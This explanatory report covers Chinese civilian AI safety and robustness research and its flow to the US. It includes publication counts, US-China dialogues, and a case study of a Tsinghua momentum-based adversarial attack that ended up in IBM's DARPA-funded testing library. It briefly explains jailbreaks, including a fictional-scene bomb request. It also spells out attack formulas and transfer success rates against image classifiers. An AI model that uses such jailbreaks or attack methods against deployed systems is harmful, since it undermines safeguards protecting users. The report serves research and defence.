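# Chinese civilian AI safety and robustness research and its flow to the United States

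## What open safety research is and how it crosses borders

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems fail or cause harm, and how to prevent it. Chinese researchers do a lot of it at universities such as Tsinghua in Beijing, state-backed laboratories such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and companies such as Alibaba. They put much of their work on public websites, including attack methods, training data, safety tests and whole models. Anyone in the United States can download this material, including engineers working for the armed forces. American and European researchers publish in the same way, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, can read their work too.

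The Chinese institutions are civilian in the sense that they do not belong to the PLA, but the label is rough. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes one member of China's main AI safety network, the China Center for Information Industry Development, which is under the industry ministry. The center provides research and technical services to the government, supports industry bodies and coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Another arm of the center works in the military industry, offering testing services and helping to develop products of "military-civilian innovation".

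### Some terms

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples and stores what it learns as a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Robustness is a model's ability to keep working correctly when its inputs are unusual or someone has manipulated them. A road-sign reader that still recognises a stop sign under snow is robust to snow. It may still fail on an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that the model gets it wrong. For example, the model might label an altered photograph a speed limit sign when a person would still see a stop sign.

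Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before others do. For example, a company about to release a chatbot might pay a chemist to try to get nerve agent recipes out of it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to do what its safety training forbids. An old example is to ask for a scene from a novel in which one character explains to another in detail how to build a bomb.

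Testers usually report the result as an attack success rate, the percentage of attack attempts that produce the forbidden or wrong output. If 200 jailbreak prompts yield 30 forbidden answers, the rate is 15%. The rate depends heavily on which prompts testers choose, how many times they try each one, and which answers they count as forbidden. If a request has a 5% chance of getting through on each independent try, someone who asks ten times has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of succeeding at least once. Two labs can therefore correctly report 5% and 40% for the same model if one tries each request once and the other tries it ten times.

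An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The leading American companies keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers, and the public uses those models through a website or an app. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is open-weight. A student in Ohio can run it on a rented computer, retrain it on new data and train the safeguards out of it, all without asking DeepSeek. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. It also points out that once a developer has released the weights, the risks spread internationally and nobody can take the weights back.

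### Papers, datasets, code and weights

Published research comes in several forms, and a foreign reader gets something different from each. For example, a university group in Beijing might find a new kind of jailbreak that an engineer in California wants to protect a chatbot against.

If the group publishes only a paper, the engineer learns that the attack exists, roughly how it works and how often it succeeded in Beijing. Learning that it exists may be the most valuable part, since a defender cannot prepare for an attack they have never heard of. But the engineer still has to write the attack program from a description, and papers leave out details. The rebuilt version often gives different results, and it can take weeks to find out why.

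A dataset is a file of examples, here perhaps 500 attack prompts, with model answers that people in Beijing have labelled harmful or harmless. It saves the engineer the slow, unpleasant work of writing and labelling the examples. The engineer can send the prompts to the chatbot the same afternoon, or use them to train it to refuse. The labels reflect the labellers' idea of what counts as harmful, which the engineer may not share.

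A code library is a collection of programs that other people can run and build into their own. With the Beijing group's library, the engineer can attack a different model by changing a setting, and can compare several models under identical conditions. Using the library takes some trust, because the engineer is running a stranger's software on their own machines.

The group might also train a guard model, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, and release its weights. The engineer could then install it without paying for the training or understanding the jailbreak. The engineer could also study its internals, which the maker of a closed model does not allow. But the engineer can't tell from the weights what data the model was trained on, or be sure that nobody planted a hidden behaviour.

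### What counts as safety

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "safety" for accidents and "security" for attackers. A Chinese paper on AI *anquan* may be about a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice or a thief who steals a model, and readers can't tell which from the title. Official usage also includes the control of political content. Singer and colleagues found this range in the tests that Chinese institutions run. Some tests check for outputs that the Chinese government considers harmful to the national image. Others check whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals, much as British or American testers would. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, have all worked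 on safety evaluation.

The term "AI safety research" covers different work in China and the United States. Official Chinese usage includes testing whether a chatbot embarrasses the government, which an American would probably classify as censorship. Any comparison of how many safety papers each country publishes depends on whether the person counting includes such work.

The English word "safety" has no fixed meaning either. Singer and colleagues note that some national AI safety institutes concentrate on privacy, bias and abusive images, and others on catastrophic risks. The American institute has dropped the word from its name and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. China's counterpart, launched in February 2025, is called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in English, but its Chinese name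 puts "development" before *anquan*. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions with Tsinghua at its centre. When Singer and colleagues wrote, it represented China abroad and did not test models itself.

Chinese and American safety research overlaps most clearly on frontier risks, which are severe dangers from the most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or loss of human control.

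### Sharing by accident and sharing on purpose

De facto sharing happens when knowledge reaches a rival state because someone published it openly, without an agreement to share it. In the example, the engineer in California benefited from the Beijing group's work, although the group did not set out to help and its members probably wanted citations. Deliberate exchange requires two parties to agree on what to share. China and the United States also had some of this in 2026, when their governments opened a dialogue on AI and scientists from both countries contributed to two joint documents, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the Singapore Consensus.

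US and Chinese officials held an earlier government dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. It also lists the approach to open-source models among the matters that a new dialogue would have to address.

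The new attempt began within trade talks. China and the United States held their first AI dialogue under that arrangement in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to the United States, they agreed to a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange would be a clear case of deliberately sharing safety knowledge.

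Trump and Xi reached a narrower agreement when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, at least by Bessent's account. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent mentioned no exchange of testing methods, and it is not clear from that account whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. Two days before the meeting, public statements had not specified who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds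 Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. In the meantime, an American tester who wants to know how Chinese laboratories evaluate their models will probably learn more from the laboratories' papers than from the talks.

The joint documents contain more, though at a general level. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) synthesises existing research. Two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, served as senior advisers, and one of the writers works at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The advisory panel's published list of countries includes China but not the United States, although many of the writers and advisers work at American universities. The companies that reviewed the text include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind but no Chinese developer.

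Chinese companies are much more visible in the Singapore Consensus, which grew out of a meeting in May 2026. Staff of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group contributed to it alongside staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all in a personal capacity. Casper and Mindermann argue that although companies and countries compete on what AI can do, research on managing its risks is often in everyone's interest, at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property, and much of it can be shared with little or no competitive disadvantage. The Singapore Consensus itself is a list of research priorities. Neither it nor a survey of the literature gives engineers a new attack or dataset, so for those, people in each country still rely on what the other publishes.

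### Two claims and three measures

Some people think this knowledge flows mainly out of the West, because Western researchers defined most of the problems, American companies build the strongest models, and Chinese groups read and adapt their work. Others think it now flows both ways, because Chinese groups publish original attacks, datasets, safety tests and open weights that American researchers build on.

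Singer and colleagues offer some support for the Western view. They trace Chinese interest in AI safety first to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, then to international events that made the subject respectable in China, such as the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and a San Francisco nonprofit's statement on extinction risk. CnAISDA followed the first American and British institutes, and Singer and colleagues treat it as an example of a different political system adopting ideas from abroad. But their account covers the history of ideas and institutions, not whose datasets people use or whose models they analyze, and the answer there could be different.

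It helps to measure output, uptake and military value separately. Output is the amount of safety research a country publishes. Uptake is the use others make of that work, which shows in citations, reused code and data, and models studied. Military value is how much the work helps, or could help, a country's armed forces. For Chinese civilian research, the question is mainly what the American armed forces could gain.

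A country can easily produce more safety research than another and still have less of it used abroad. China could publish more safety papers than the United States and still see Americans use few of them, if many repeat known results or deal with political content that American developers have no reason to test for. A country with modest output can also have its work widely used, because a convenient code library or a good set of model weights can end up in thousands of laboratories, while most papers find few readers. Use is also hard to track, since a citation may be only a polite mention, and a company that tests its product on a Chinese dataset has no particular reason to announce it.

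Military value depends only loosely on the other two. An obscure paper on hiding vehicles from the software that scans aerial photographs might matter more to an air force than a jailbreak dataset that hundreds of academics have used. Military value also depends on the form of the work. A rule against running Chinese models on military networks would remove most of the weights' value to the military, but its engineers could still read the papers.

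## How much safety research China publishes, and who writes it

American institutions publish more AI safety research than Chinese ones, at least on the broadest count. China already publishes more on robustness, a large part of the field, and its output has been growing much faster in the rest.

The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University. It covers English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024, and counts an article towards a country's total if at least one author works at an organisation there. The observatory's *Adversarial machine learning* uses the same rule for research on how attackers fool models and how to stop them, which is the nearest thing to a count of robustness research.

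| Field and country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Share of world total | Growth | Citations per article | Articles in the most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 48.1 | 1,643 (13.9% of its own) |
| AI safety, China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 35.5 | 916 (13.5%) |
| Adversarial machine learning, United States | 6,064 | 18% | −9% | 43.3 | 854 (14.1%) |
| Adversarial machine learning, China | 8,984 | 27% | 105% | 25.9 | 1,084 (12.1%) |

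The last column rests on an inference. Each field has a smaller set of articles with far more citations, which is apparently the most-cited tenth. For AI safety, that set contains 1,643 American articles and 916 Chinese ones. Dividing each count by that country's share of the set gives a total of about 5,500 articles, out of 56,000 worldwide. The same calculation for adversarial machine learning gives about 3,300 out of 33,000.

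Chinese and American AI safety articles are about equally likely to be among the most-cited tenth of articles in the field, even though the average American article has a third more citations. Both countries exceed the 10% share that would be typical. About three quarters of the gap in average citations comes from the top tenth, where American articles average 235.3 citations and Chinese ones 171.8. The other American articles average roughly 18 citations and the other Chinese ones roughly 14. Some of the gap also exists because Chinese output grew so quickly that more of the Chinese articles are recent and have had less time to collect citations.

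The United States published 66% more safety articles in 2024 than in 2019, and China published 365% more. If each country's output grew at a steady rate between those years, American institutions published about 2,500 articles in 2024 and Chinese institutions about 2,100. At the same rates, China would have passed the United States during 2025. These estimates are rough because growth is rarely steady.

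China passed the United States in the number of robustness articles some time ago. Over the six years, Chinese institutions published 48% more articles on adversarial machine learning than American ones, and American output shrank slightly. But American articles average 43.3 citations against 25.9 for Chinese ones, so they have more citations in total, about 263,000 to 233,000.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, ranks countries by their share of the most-cited 10% of papers in each of several dozen technologies. ASPI (2023) found that China led in adversarial AI, but that Australia, Britain and the United States were ahead when their output was combined. The three countries are also ahead in Emerging Technology Observatory data for a slightly later period, with 39% of the most-cited articles to China's 32%, though the 39% counts some joint papers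 more than once.

ASPI moved its data to a subscription model in 2025, according to its *Funding & Team* page, so it offers no free up-to-date figure for adversarial AI. In its public summary of the March 2026 update, ASPI put China first in 69 of 74 technologies. It rated 41 of them as being at high risk of Chinese monopoly, meaning that China has at least eight of the ten leading institutions and publishes more than three times as much highly cited work as its nearest competitor. On the Observatory's numbers, adversarial machine learning meets the first condition, with nine Chinese institutions in the top ten and one from Singapore, but falls far short of the second, because China's lead in highly cited articles is only about 27%.

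### The reversal of 2025

Another count shows a much larger shift toward China. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts papers on "responsible AI" at six leading conferences, a category that covers security and safety, fairness, privacy, and transparency. The conferences accepted 812 such papers from China and 394 from the United States in 2025, compared with 322 and 788 in 2024.

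The total number of responsible AI papers at these conferences rose by 19% in a year, from 1,278 to 1,521. The American share fell from 62% to 26%, while the Chinese share rose from 25% to 53%. The number of American papers therefore roughly halved, which is unusual for a country's research output in a single year, especially when the field as a whole is growing.

The choice of conferences doesn't explain it, because Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) used the same six. NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI cover all of AI, while FAccT and AIES specialise in fairness and ethics.

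The method did change, however. The 2025 edition counted 669 American papers and 268 Chinese ones for 2024, out of the same 1,278. A year later the team had raised both figures by about a fifth, so it must have changed how it assigns papers to countries or found affiliations it had missed. The ratio of American to Chinese papers only moved from 2.5 to 2.4, so the change can't have produced the reversal by itself. But it does show that the country figures depend on choices the reader can't see. In the appendix, Stanford HAI explains that the team found the papers by searching for keywords and then checking the results by hand or with a language model, but not how it assigned them to countries. If the team processed the 2025 papers differently from the 2024 ones, or was missing affiliations for a batch of American authors, part of the reversal would be artificial. It is also odd that 394 is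 exactly half of 788, though that may be a coincidence.

Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publishing overall. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026) quotes the Index's figures for 2024, when China published 17.8% of the world's AI papers and the United States 7.3%. But American responsible AI papers outnumbered Chinese ones by more than two to one that year, so China's overall lead, which already existed, can't explain the change in 2025. CIW instead calls the jump a structural shift in what Chinese institutions study, which could account for the rise in Chinese papers but not the fall in American ones.

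Outside evidence supports the direction of the change better than its size. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) analysed every paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2024 and 2025 and found that China had become the largest contributor. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,046 authorship entries from China and 9,058 from the United States, a ratio of 1.3 to 1. These figures cover all of AI and count authors, so papers with more authors weigh more. Still, a Chinese lead of about a third at the largest of the six conferences makes a two-to-one lead in responsible AI, where China had been far behind a year earlier, look too large.

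China probably did overtake the United States in 2025, since the steady-growth estimate from the Observatory's data gives the same year. The 812-to-394 figure shouldn't carry much weight until Stanford's team publishes its method for assigning countries or another year of data confirms it.

### Papers on frontier risks

Most of these papers have little to do with frontier risks. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024), the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI counted an average of nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier risks over the six months before publication. Their subjects included making a language model forget dangerous knowledge, the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and tests for whether a model seeks power or is aware of itself. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial portion of them.

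Fifteen frontier safety papers a month is 180 a year, equal to about a twelfth of the estimated 2,100 Chinese safety articles published in 2024. The comparison is loose because the two organisations searched in different places and used different definitions, but frontier work was clearly a small part of the whole. A foreign tester concerned with biological weapons or loss of control had perhaps a dozen Chinese groups to follow in 2024 and could have read everything they published.

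The figure is more than two years old, and the rate has almost certainly risen since. Concordia AI announced a new edition of the report, with an interactive website, in its *AI Safety in China* newsletter on July 14, 2026. An earlier issue, *AI Safety in China #23*, mentions Chinese papers on safe models for protein design and on measuring the risk that AI agents copy themselves.

### The main producers

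Tsinghua University is the largest Chinese producer of AI safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory credits it with 588 articles, second in the world to Carnegie Mellon University's 646. Tsinghua ranks first by number of articles in the most-cited 10%, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126. Those 145 are about a quarter of its safety articles. Carnegie Mellon's articles still have more citations on average, 90.3 to 56.5.

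The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body that runs research institutes nationwide, comes next in AI safety with 494 articles and leads the world in adversarial machine learning with 545. Its university has 355 in that field, but many researchers belong to both institutions and may list both on a paper, so adding the two figures could count some articles twice.

Seven of the world's ten largest producers of AI safety articles are American, and only two, Tsinghua and the Academy, are Chinese. In adversarial machine learning, no American organisation is in the top ten. Zhejiang University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Xidian University, the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, Peking University and Wuhan University have each published between 200 and 350 articles in that field. An American engineer looking for new attacks on image recognition therefore has many more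 Chinese groups to follow than someone interested in frontier risks. Peking University has published fewer articles than most of these universities, at 218, but they average 57.8 citations, the highest of any Chinese institution in the top ten, according to Emerging Technology Observatory data.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the best-known Chinese names in AI safety, is in neither top ten, although it has considerable influence inside China. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the national standards group for AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and for countries to recognise each other's test results. The group's vice-chairs include people from a government research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), as well as from the Ministry of Public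 Security's Third Research Institute and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. A paper from Zhou's laboratory might therefore lead to a rule for Chinese developers more easily than one from a university group.

CAICT mostly produces tests and reports. In *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes how the institute invited companies to register for its first safety assessments of the year. The issue also includes a translation of CAICT's November 2025 research report on AI safety and security. A count of English-language articles would leave that report out.

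Beijing has two institutes whose names are easy to confuse. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence builds models, while the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is newer, smaller and focused on safety. Zeng Yi directs the safety institute and also works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so a single paper by Zeng can count toward the totals of both.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is mainly a convener. In 2025 it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference, China's largest AI gathering, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference. Its member institutions write the papers and publish them under their own names.

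Among Chinese companies, Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, has published the most, with 162 articles on AI safety and 128 on adversarial machine learning. Alibaba has 125 on each. Microsoft has published more than any of them in both fields, with 326 and 140. Alibaba has about as many safety articles as Meta, which has 124, and Alibaba's are cited slightly more on average. Baidu and Huawei have published less, as has the State Grid Corporation, the state-owned electricity company. Its 36 articles on adversarial machine learning are presumably about protecting the software that runs the grid.

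Ant Group, the payments company behind Alipay, is in neither top ten. Stanford HAI reproduces results from a test of one narrow kind of reliability, how often models add false information when they summarise news articles. An Ant Group model had the lowest rate of the 15 shown, at 1.8%.

DeepSeek is also missing from the company rankings, partly because the period begins in 2019 and DeepSeek was founded in 2023. Developers' priorities may be another reason. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations at this year's World AI Conference, concludes that China's leading developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, not as a research priority of their own. Several interviewees blamed American limits on chip exports, which they said leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for testing. They have an interest in saying so, though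 the argument isn't absurd. If Asia Society is right, Chinese safety papers come largely from universities and the older internet companies, and the developers of the strongest Chinese models write relatively few.

### What the counts miss

The categories are very broad. Stanford's team searches for papers with keywords such as "attacks", "audits", "fraud detection", "causal reasoning" and "unfairness". A language model then checks most of the results and people check the most ambiguous ones, which removes some irrelevant papers. But a paper on detecting whether a hiring program discriminates against women and a paper on hiding a tank from a drone each count as one responsible AI paper. Only 641 of the 1,521 papers in 2025 were about security and safety, so at least 171 of China's 812 were about something else. The true number is probably much higher, since some of the 641 came from other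 countries.

The Observatory's category has a similar problem. One of its ten largest corporate producers of AI safety articles is Robert Bosch, the German maker of car parts, which suggests that the category includes a good deal of work on making self-driving cars safe. Readers may assume that China's 6,772 "AI safety" articles are all about chatbots and catastrophic risks. The category also omits some robustness research. China has more articles on adversarial machine learning than on AI safety, so at least 2,212 of the adversarial machine learning articles must fall outside the safety count.

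The two Observatory counts cover only articles in English. China's total would be higher with Chinese-language work included, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Some articles lack information about where their authors work, so they count toward the world total but not toward any country's.

Under the Observatory's rule, a paper with authors in more than one country counts once for each country, so a paper by a student at Tsinghua and a professor at Stanford adds one to China's total and one to America's. By Stanford HAI's count, the ten leading contributors to the 2025 conferences have 1,811 responsible AI papers between them, but the conferences accepted only 1,521 such papers from the entire world. At least 290 of the entries are therefore repeats.

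Some analysts avoid the problem by crediting half of each joint paper to China and half to the United States. The totals then add up, but the split hides the papers that are most interesting for a study of how knowledge crosses borders, those where it crossed before publication. A separate row for joint papers would be better, and it would also change the size of the American lead. If 1,000 of the safety articles from 2019 to 2024 had authors in both countries, the United States would have 10,829 without an author in China, China would have 5,772 without an author in the United States, and the ratio would rise from 1.7 to 1.9.

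## Robustness methods for image recognition and their use in US test software

China leads in the number of articles on adversarial machine learning, but that count doesn't show whether Americans use the work. The path of one attack from Tsinghua into American software is easier to trace than most. The attack improved on an American method, won a contest that Google organised, and was added to a software library that the Pentagon's research agency helped to fund.

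### The American starting point

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "school bus". During training, a number called the loss measures how wrong the answers are, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce it. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues at Google published an attack that works the other way round. It leaves the weights alone and changes the picture so that the loss goes up. They called it the fast gradient sign method:

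x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label and J is the loss. The gradient ∇J has one entry for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. The attack uses only the sign of each entry, brightening the pixel by ε if the sign is positive and darkening it by ε if it is negative. On the pixel scale of 0 to 255, an ε of 8 moves a pixel at 120 to 128 or 112, a change a person would struggle to notice.

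A single-step attack works well only if the loss keeps rising in the same direction throughout the step, which it often doesn't. Alexey Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio therefore split the step into many small ones and recalculated the gradient after each. Their iterative attack makes the model misclassify images nearly every time.

Both attacks need the model's weights to compute the gradient. Someone who wants to fool a model whose weights are hidden has to attack a model they do have and hope that the altered picture also fools the hidden one. Researchers call this transfer, and it often happens because models that learn from similar pictures end up with similar boundaries between categories. The iterative attack is far stronger than the single-step attack against the attacker's own model, but it transfers worse.

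### Adding momentum

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, found a way round this trade-off. Six of the seven authors worked at Tsinghua and the other at Intel's laboratory in China. Their attack keeps a running sum of gradients, g, and moves the picture by the sign of that sum:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

At each step the program divides the new gradient by the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so that one unusually large gradient does not outweigh the others. It then multiplies the running sum of earlier gradients by a decay factor μ, adds the scaled gradient, and moves every pixel by α in the direction of the result. If μ is 0, this is the ordinary iterative attack.

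For example, a pixel might start at a brightness of 100 and be changed in three steps of 5, with a decay factor of 1. If its normalised gradients are 0.6, −0.2 and 0.5 (unrealistically large for a single pixel, but easy to add), the running sums are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9. All are positive, so the pixel moves to 105, 110 and 115. The ordinary iterative attack follows each gradient separately, so the pixel moves to 105, back to 100 and up to 105 again. With a decay factor of 0.3, the second sum would be −0.02, and the pixel would turn back at that step. Dong and colleagues tried decay factors from 0 to 2 and found that attacks transferred best at about 1.

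Momentum helps an attack transfer between models because their decision boundaries are roughly the same but differ in fine detail. The ordinary iterative attack follows the detail and can end up in a small region that only the attacker's own model misclassifies. Momentum keeps a running sum of gradients, which smooths out brief reversals, so the image keeps moving in a direction more likely to fool other models too.

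Dong and colleagues tested this on 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and let each pixel value change by up to 16. They computed the attacks on Inception v3, a Google classifier, and then tried the altered pictures on other models.

| Attack | Inception v3 (the attacker has it) | Inception v4 (hidden) | Hardened Inception-ResNet v2 (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
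| Single step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 4.8% |
| Iterative | 100.0% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Iterative with momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 7.8% |

Momentum more than doubled the iterative attack's success rate on Inception v4. Dong and colleagues mention that steadier steps may also help by producing a larger total change to the picture. The pixel above ended 15 levels from where it started with momentum and only 5 without. But the size of the change can't fully explain the improvement. The single-step attack moves every pixel by 16 levels, the most the limit allows, yet it fooled Inception v4 on only 28.2% of pictures.

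Momentum alone rarely fooled the hardened model, which had been trained on attacked pictures. Dong and colleagues did better by attacking several models at once, averaging the raw scores the models gave each label. A picture that fools six models is more likely to fool a seventh. With momentum, this method fooled three hardened models on 23% to 40% of pictures without access to the model being attacked, compared with 10% to 19% without momentum.

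American companies helped fund the work. The acknowledgements list Nvidia, Microsoft Research Asia and a joint institute of Tsinghua and Intel, alongside China's National Natural Science Foundation.

### The 2017 contest

Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, organised a public contest at the 2017 NIPS (now NeurIPS) conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) explains that researchers who test their own defences can easily miss the attack that would break them. So Google ran every entrant's attack on 5,000 previously unpublished pictures and fed the results to every entrant's defence. The contest received 91 attacks meant to cause any wrong label, 65 meant to cause a chosen wrong label, and 107 defences.

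A Tsinghua team that included Dong came first in all three tracks. Its attack caused a wrong label 78.2% of the time, narrowly ahead of the runner-up's 77.7% and well above the 34.6% of the single-step attack that Google supplied as a baseline. The runner-up did much better against its most difficult opponent, fooling it on 34% of pictures, compared with 14% for the Tsinghua attack. In the track where attacks had to produce a chosen wrong label, the Tsinghua attack scored 40.2% and the baseline 20.0%. The team saw no transfer between models in that track and attacked well-known public models, presumably because it expected many of the defenders to have built on them.

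The team's winning defence was a second neural network that cleaned up each picture before it reached the classifier. The network estimates the noise in the picture and subtracts it. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes how the team trained the network on the output of 14 kinds of attack. During training, the team compared the classifier's internal response to the cleaned picture with its response to the original, because small errors in the pixels can grow as they pass through a classifier's layers.

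The defence labelled 95.3% of attacked pictures correctly, but only 11.8% of those altered by the attack that worked best against it. The defence with the highest worst-case score, 53.6%, finished 24th overall. An engineer protecting a real system might well prefer that entry, since a real attacker can keep trying until something works.

Others soon improved on the winning attack. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), from a group at Johns Hopkins University in Maryland, kept the momentum from the Tsinghua attack and also resized the picture at random before each gradient calculation. This fooled a set of contest defences and baseline models 73.0% of the time on average, against 66.4% for the Tsinghua entry. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) also took gradients at several points near the current picture and added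 them to the running sum. Researchers at the Chinese armed forces' National University of Defense Technology in Changsha have worked on the method too, co-writing *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks*.

### IBM's library and DARPA's money

IBM's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, or ART, is a free collection of attacks and defences that developers can run on their own models. IBM added the Tsinghua attack in version 1.11.0, nearly five years after the paper, according to release notes reproduced by the software security company Safety. The same release added momentum as an option in the library's main iterative attack, which is off by default according to the *art.attacks.evasion* documentation. CleverHans, an older library that Goodfellow helped start, also has a version of the Tsinghua attack.

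ART's version of the attack may not have worked. In April 2024 a user reported in *Attack > Evasion > Momentum Iterative Method* (eliegoudout, 2024) that the library failed to carry the running sum from one step to the next, at least when it ran on TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. The user concluded that the attack was really just the ordinary iterative one. If so, anyone who used it to test a model against an attacker without access to the weights would have overestimated the model's safety. Going by Dong and colleagues' figures for Inception v4, they might have measured a success rate of 23% where the real attack reaches 49%. The list of changes for a later version, in NewReleases' *ART 1.18.0*, includes a fix to how the library scales some gradients, but nothing about the running sum.

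The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, supported the library through a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2021) described the programme's aim as developing a new generation of defences against attacks on machine learning and a common testbed for measuring them. IBM acknowledges that DARPA partly funded ART, under contract HR001120C0013, but doesn't give the amount. The library already existed when GARD began, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* quotes Bruce Draper, who ran the programme, as saying that GARD "made it better". Draper expected the users to include the armed forces, other parts of government and private companies.

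DARPA now offers ART to the public together with Armory, a testbed for repeating evaluations under the same conditions. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing, lists both tools on its website. An American military tester who follows those links will find an attack from Tsinghua in ART. There is no public record of whether any military tester has used the attack or whether DARPA funded its code.

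ART had been downloaded 1.9 million times worldwide by June 2026, including about 28,000 times in the latest month, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page. Many of these downloads are automatic, because software projects often reinstall their libraries each time they run their tests. The latest version dated from July 2025, so development seems to have slowed.

### Training on attacked pictures

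The main defence against all these attacks is adversarial training, which means attacking the model during training and teaching it to give the right answer anyway. Aleksander Madry and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of ( maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) )

θ stands for the model's weights and δ for the change to the picture. The inner part looks for the change, within the limit ε, that does the most damage to the current model. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that worst case. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so in practice the training program runs an iterative attack on each batch of pictures and then updates the weights. If the attack takes ten steps, training costs about eleven times as much as usual.

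Suppose that photographs of ships tend to be bluer than other photographs by about 3 levels out of 255. A normal classifier may use the tint to recognise ships. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels can remove the tint and add the opposite one. Adversarial training penalises a model for relying on the tint, so the weights shift towards features that a change of 8 levels can't hide, such as the shape of the hull. The model's accuracy on ordinary photographs falls because it loses the tint as a clue.

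Kurakin and colleagues warned that an adversarially trained model may resist only the attack used in its training, or only changes of the size it was trained on. A larger change to the background can fool it even when a person would find the picture easy to recognize.

### Where Chinese work stands on the leaderboard

RobustBench, a leaderboard that European and American universities set up, ranks defences under a common test, mainly AutoAttack, which combines several attacks from the University of Tübingen in Germany. AutoAttack has largely replaced testing with a single attack such as Dong and colleagues'. RobustBench doesn't accept defences that involve randomness, since they often just make the gradient harder to calculate. This rule would have excluded the defence that came second in Google's contest.

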